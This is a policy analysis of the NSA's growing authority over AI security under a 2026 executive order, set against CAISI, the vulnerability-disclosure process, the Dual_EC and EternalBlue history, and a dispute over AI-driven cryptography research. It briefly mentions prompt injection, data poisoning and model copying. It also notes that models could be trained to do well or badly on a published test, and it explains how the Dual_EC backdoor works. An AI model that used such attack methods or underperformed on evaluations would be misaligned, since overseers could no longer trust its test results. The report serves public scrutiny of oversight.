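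CAISI and the NSA were interested in the same models. In April 2026 both had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The overlap caused friction. The Washington Post reported in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described the plans for the executive order as a sign that the administration preferred the intelligence community to lead.

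The final order largely confirms this. The three secretaries must consult Commerce, through NIST, and other departments about the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about a determination. The director must consult CISA, which also helps to develop the benchmark. The order directs CISA to issue binding directives on the defense of civilian federal networks, and to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA also joins the NSA in advising a new Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws.

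| Body | Main work on AI security | Part in Executive Order 14409 | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center | Guidance, and voluntary partnerships with industry | None named | None |
| NSA director | Oversees the security of national security systems | Helps develop the benchmark and makes the determination | Over national security systems, but not over AI developers under this order |
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements and writes guidance | Not named, but its parent NIST is consulted | None |
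| CISA | Protects civilian federal networks and advises critical infrastructure | Helps develop the benchmark and is consulted on the determination | Over civilian federal agencies |

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

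Budd called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and sent its director a copy. He did not want to push the agency out, but argued that it and CAISI are useful in different ways. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and outside researchers could build on its work. A classified benchmark can't do either. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier company.

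CAISI still publishes some work, including the October 2026 document on incidents during AI training and evaluation, which it led and the center joined. That document contains advice rather than the test results Budd was asking about. It does show that the two bodies still work together, even though the duty to coordinate proposed in the 2024 bill never became law.

### Reports that the NSA slows releases

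On 6 December 2026 the news site Axios published the strongest claim so far about the NSA's influence on AI companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

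Both claims are thinly sourced. VandeHei said he had spent the week between Washington and San Francisco, but he did not name or describe a source for either claim, and he gave no model, company or date. The second claim is about the administration, which may mean the White House or the Commerce Department rather than the NSA. The article does not mention the center. Most of it concerns a separate matter, the administration's request that AI companies pause some work on cryptography.

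There is better evidence that the administration has influenced a release. In June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The public release followed in July. The episode makes VandeHei's broader account more believable, but RANE does not attribute the pressure to the NSA.

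A short delay would be consistent with the order, since a developer who volunteers for the review may hold a model back for up to 30 days. But the order gives nobody the power to reject a model, so if officials have rejected any, they must have relied on persuasion or another law.

VandeHei also thought the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" helped Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, get chosen to lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Task Force. That is speculation, but the appointment puts another intelligence official in a leading position on AI policy.

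### Where the center sits now

The NSA began to reorganize in September 2026. Matishak reported, from anonymous sources, that Gen. Joshua Rudd, its director, was replacing the existing directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The aim was to get intelligence to military users faster. Rudd told the workforce early that month and allowed 30 days to carry out the changes. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave October as the expected start of implementation. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) reported that Nakasone, who created the AI Security Center, thought the overhaul was "probably needed" but warned that its success would depend on how well the agency carried it out.

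The AI mission center is separate from the AI Security Center. A mission center replaces one of the agency's largest divisions and has its own chief, while the AI Security Center has been a unit inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Either the new AI division or the cybersecurity division could absorb it. A unit that protects AI systems might get more technical help in a division devoted to AI, but security could easily come second if that division's main job is to use AI for spying and combat.

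On paper, the center is still part of the Collaboration Center, whose future is unclear. The NSA's website menu still listed it there on 2 December. The agency had edited that entry in October to insert the new name without moving it, so the listing is less likely to be out of date, although websites often lag behind reorganizations.

The law also supports the old arrangement, because Congress told the director to establish the AI Security Center "within" the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Congress did not say whether a later director may move it. Rudd could probably put the whole Collaboration Center under a new division without legal difficulty, but abolishing it would leave the AI Security Center without the parent organization that Congress chose. He may have to decide soon, since a former official told Matishak that the five mission centers should be fully operational by January.

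## Whether a signals intelligence agency should lead AI security

The NSA has skills that AI security needs and few civilian agencies can match. It also breaks into networks as part of its job, has probably sabotaged a security standard before, and does most of its work where outsiders cannot check it. These last three facts count more against the director's new power over AI models than against the center's published advice, which readers can test. Both sides argue mostly about the agency as a whole and rarely about the center.

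### The case for the NSA

In 2023, Nakasone argued for the NSA's role by citing its existing duties and its foreign intelligence. A defender who can read an attacker's plans may be able to warn a company in time.

VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models in tests and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. "Only" is probably too strong, since CAISI also tests models and he doesn't compare the two agencies. But the NSA employs a great many codebreakers, and AI companies that got worrying cryptography results this year took them to the NSA as well as to CAISI.

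Some tests also need targets that a civilian laboratory may not see. In June 2026, while arguing for faster testing of models before release, Senator Mark Warner said Gen. Rudd had told him about authorized tests in which Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the NSA has issued no statement of its own, so the evidence is a senator's account of a private briefing. If his account is roughly right, the government learned something it could not have learned from tests on public software.

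Four U.S. allies, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, keep their national cybersecurity centers inside their signals intelligence agencies. The arrangement evidently works well enough for them to keep it, though their agencies face the same conflicts as the NSA.

All this supports a large role for the NSA, but not necessarily the lead. A civilian body could run the tests and borrow cleared experts from the agency. Senator Budd asked for a similar arrangement in his letter about CAISI.

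### Conflicting incentives

The NSA gets into foreign networks partly through software flaws that nobody has reported to the maker. Americans use much of the same software. Reporting a flaw lets the maker fix it for everyone, but the NSA then loses a way in. While the flaw stays unreported, Americans are exposed to anyone else who finds it. Critics infer that the NSA will sometimes keep a flaw secret when a purely defensive agency would report it.

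The government accepts the premises, because it has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or use it. The public rules for this procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, are in the US Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The process starts when an agency learns of a flaw that is "newly discovered" and not publicly known. The agency then submits a description to a secretariat, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. A review board of officials from many agencies decides whether to tell the vendor or temporarily restrict the information for intelligence or police use, as Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* explains. The default is to disclose, unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using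 the flaw. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the secretariat is the NSA, and the NSA has a great deal to lose from disclosure.

The government has published few figures on the flaws it discloses or keeps secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, but it did not say whether its hackers had used any of them first. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of which it had reviewed in earlier years. The figures did not include the number of flaws it was still keeping secret.

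It is doubtful that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process suits AI. It seems to cover flaws that a government-run model finds in ordinary software, since the rules do not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by machines. Coverage is less clear when a company's model finds the flaw and the company tells the government. The policy applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a newly discovered flaw, which seems to include a tip. But the phrase "newly discovered" has a complicated history, and Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* devotes a section to how two versions of the policy treat it.

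The volume of flaws is probably the bigger problem. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, models such as Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, too many for a committee to debate one at a time. Melissa Hathaway, whose paper features in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), argues that AI is upsetting the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Rapid7, a security company, has called for updating the equities process.

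The administration has built a separate channel for flaws that AI finds. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409, where the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department work with companies to confirm, disclose and repair these flaws. Its purpose of repair ought to reassure critics, but the NSA advises it and may therefore learn of some flaws before they are fixed.

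The review process is poorly suited to flaws in AI models themselves. Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* lists ways to attack a model that are not ordinary software bugs, such as deceiving it, poisoning its data or copying it. The policy covers "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include a model, but it excludes the misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a product has no security built in. An official could put prompt injection under either exclusion. The process also depends on vendors being able to fix a flaw once they are told about it, and developers have no complete fix for prompt injection. The NSA could probably keep a reliable method of manipulating a foreign chatbot without ever submitting it for review.

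The NSA uses Mythos for both of its missions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though its parent, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department had done so after Anthropic refused to relax limits on some military uses. In August, Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model identified weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

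Neither report describes the NSA using Mythos to break into anything. But a flaw that the model finds in a Chinese network may also exist in equipment that American hospitals use, and someone then has to decide whether to report it. A newer conflict is that the NSA is a customer for the same models that its director classifies under the executive order, so a safety review that requires early access to a model also gives the agency early access to a tool its hackers may want.

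The government's defenders reply that it does make sacrifices. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) reported the claim that "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities". Outsiders can't verify that. A better reply is that splitting the agency would not remove the choice between disclosing flaws and withholding them. The spies would still find flaws, and a separate defensive agency might never hear of them, whereas defenders inside the NSA can at least argue for disclosure. The conflict is therefore a better reason to let an inspector general audit the withheld flaws than to keep the NSA out of AI security.

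### What the NSA's record shows

The distrust has a specific history. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve (a kind of equation whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers). It worked roughly like this:

1. The generator holds a secret number, t. It multiplies Q by t and publishes most of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate as its "random" output.
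2. It multiplies P by t, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can recover the point tQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying tQ by e gives e(tQ) = t(eQ) = tP, which contains the next secret number. They can then predict every later output, and therefore the keys. Calculating e from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked e first and used it to construct them.

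In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a back door, because anyone who knew a secret number relating its constants could predict its output. In September 2013 The New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in an RSA product, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never confirmed a back door, and nobody has shown publicly that it holds the secret number, but most cryptographers believe that it does.

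In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with a different Q. An intruder had replaced that Q with another, and could probably exploit the same weakness to read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows shares files. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that others might have the tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack, which the US government later blamed on North Korea, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House released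 the equities rules that November amid concern about such losses.

In December 2013, a five-member review group that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks advised him to move the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also urged the government to support encryption standards and not undermine them. Obama did not make the split. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates, on the theory that attackers and defenders learn from each other. It partly reversed the merger in 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate with its own head. The center developed within that directorate, which the 2026 reorganization is now changing again.

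These cases all predate the center and none involves AI, but they show that the agency's defensive reputation can serve as cover and that it can lose control of what it keeps secret. Other cases count in the agency's favor. In the 1970s the NSA helped adjust the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected sabotage for years. Academics eventually found that the adjustments had made the cipher stronger against a secret method of attack, although the agency had also favored a shorter key. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit for doing so.

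Much depends on whether readers can check the center's advice. Dual_EC was dangerous because it contained two numbers that users had to accept on faith, and the center's sheets contain nothing comparable. A company that hashes its training data or restricts access to its model weights doesn't need to trust the NSA, because any competent engineer can judge whether the measures help. Companies do have to trust the agency when they rely on a classified benchmark or join one of the center's voluntary partnerships, in which they may show their weak points to an agency that employs hackers. A company considering a partnership should ask for written limits on who will see that information.

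### Secrecy and the director's authority

Developers can refuse to hand over a model under Executive Order 14409. But on the day of the order, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the label "covered frontier model" isn't voluntary, because the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense adds that the government may not tell the developer the result, since the order leaves that to officials' judgment.

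Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's control, because other departments help develop the benchmark. But those departments belong to the same administration as the director, and a developer who thinks the test is wrong has no obvious place to appeal. Liu also objects to the lack of public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners".

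Conner also asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to the allies who co-sign the center's guidance and may want to test the same models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has taken its objections to court. American judges usually defer to the government about what it may classify, so litigation is more likely to lead to disclosure of the program's rules than of the benchmark.

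There are good reasons to classify the tests. A published set of hard hacking problems would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The tests may also reveal which techniques the NSA knows. AI companies already keep quiet about their own methods in cryptography, so they accept some secrecy of this kind. The label may also place little burden on a developer. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a model, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said cutting this to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

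These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but not how many models the director has labeled, how a developer can dispute a result or who qualifies as a trusted partner. The secrecy is worse now that CAISI has lost its freedom to publish, because its reports were the nearest thing to a public check.

Liu proposes two remedies. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, would assess the standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The centers already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers, but they do receive Defense Department funding, and the Institute for Defense Analyses has long done mathematical research for the NSA. They could catch technical errors but would be a weak check on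 the agency's motives. Publishing the criteria would be cheaper and would reveal no secrets.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

A dispute over encryption now tests these arguments. VandeHei reports that it began in private over the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three companies paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November.

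On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. The agency said in a release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption, and that adversaries were already storing encrypted material to read later. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the main older methods.

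In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them. They said they were restricting access to the findings, withholding their methods and moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. They did not mention a pause, but they defended this kind of testing as best practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

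Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and welcomes closer work with security agencies, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that no country or handful of laboratories can keep a mathematical discovery to itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this doesn't weaken her argument.

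According to Geo News, the NSA is now considering much more than a pause. Its proposals include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that the controls would fail because foreign companies would do the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think the controls would harm national security.

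The NSA's incentives look better than its critics might expect. Foreign governments can read its advice too, and every target that adopts stronger encryption becomes harder to spy on. The push also had a basis in existing policy, as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that a deadline in the agency's own encryption rules was due on 1 January. A careful defender would ask for silence while people upgrade, but so would a codebreaker, and a guaranteed first look would let the agency use a weakness before the owners of affected systems could fix it. Knowing how long the NSA holds such findings, and whether they go through the equities process, would help distinguish the two motives, but neither is public.

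After Dual_EC, nobody should switch encryption methods merely because the NSA recommends it. But the reasons for upgrading don't depend on the agency's word, since two companies found weaknesses independently and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. NIST also chose the post-quantum standards through a years-long public competition in which academics from many countries designed the candidates and attacked each other's work. Some cryptographers, notably Daniel J. Bernstein, still suspect the NSA of influencing the process.

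The complaint about secrecy is the strongest. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The NSA has shown its draft rules to AI companies but has not published them for the academics and foreign employees whose work they could restrict.
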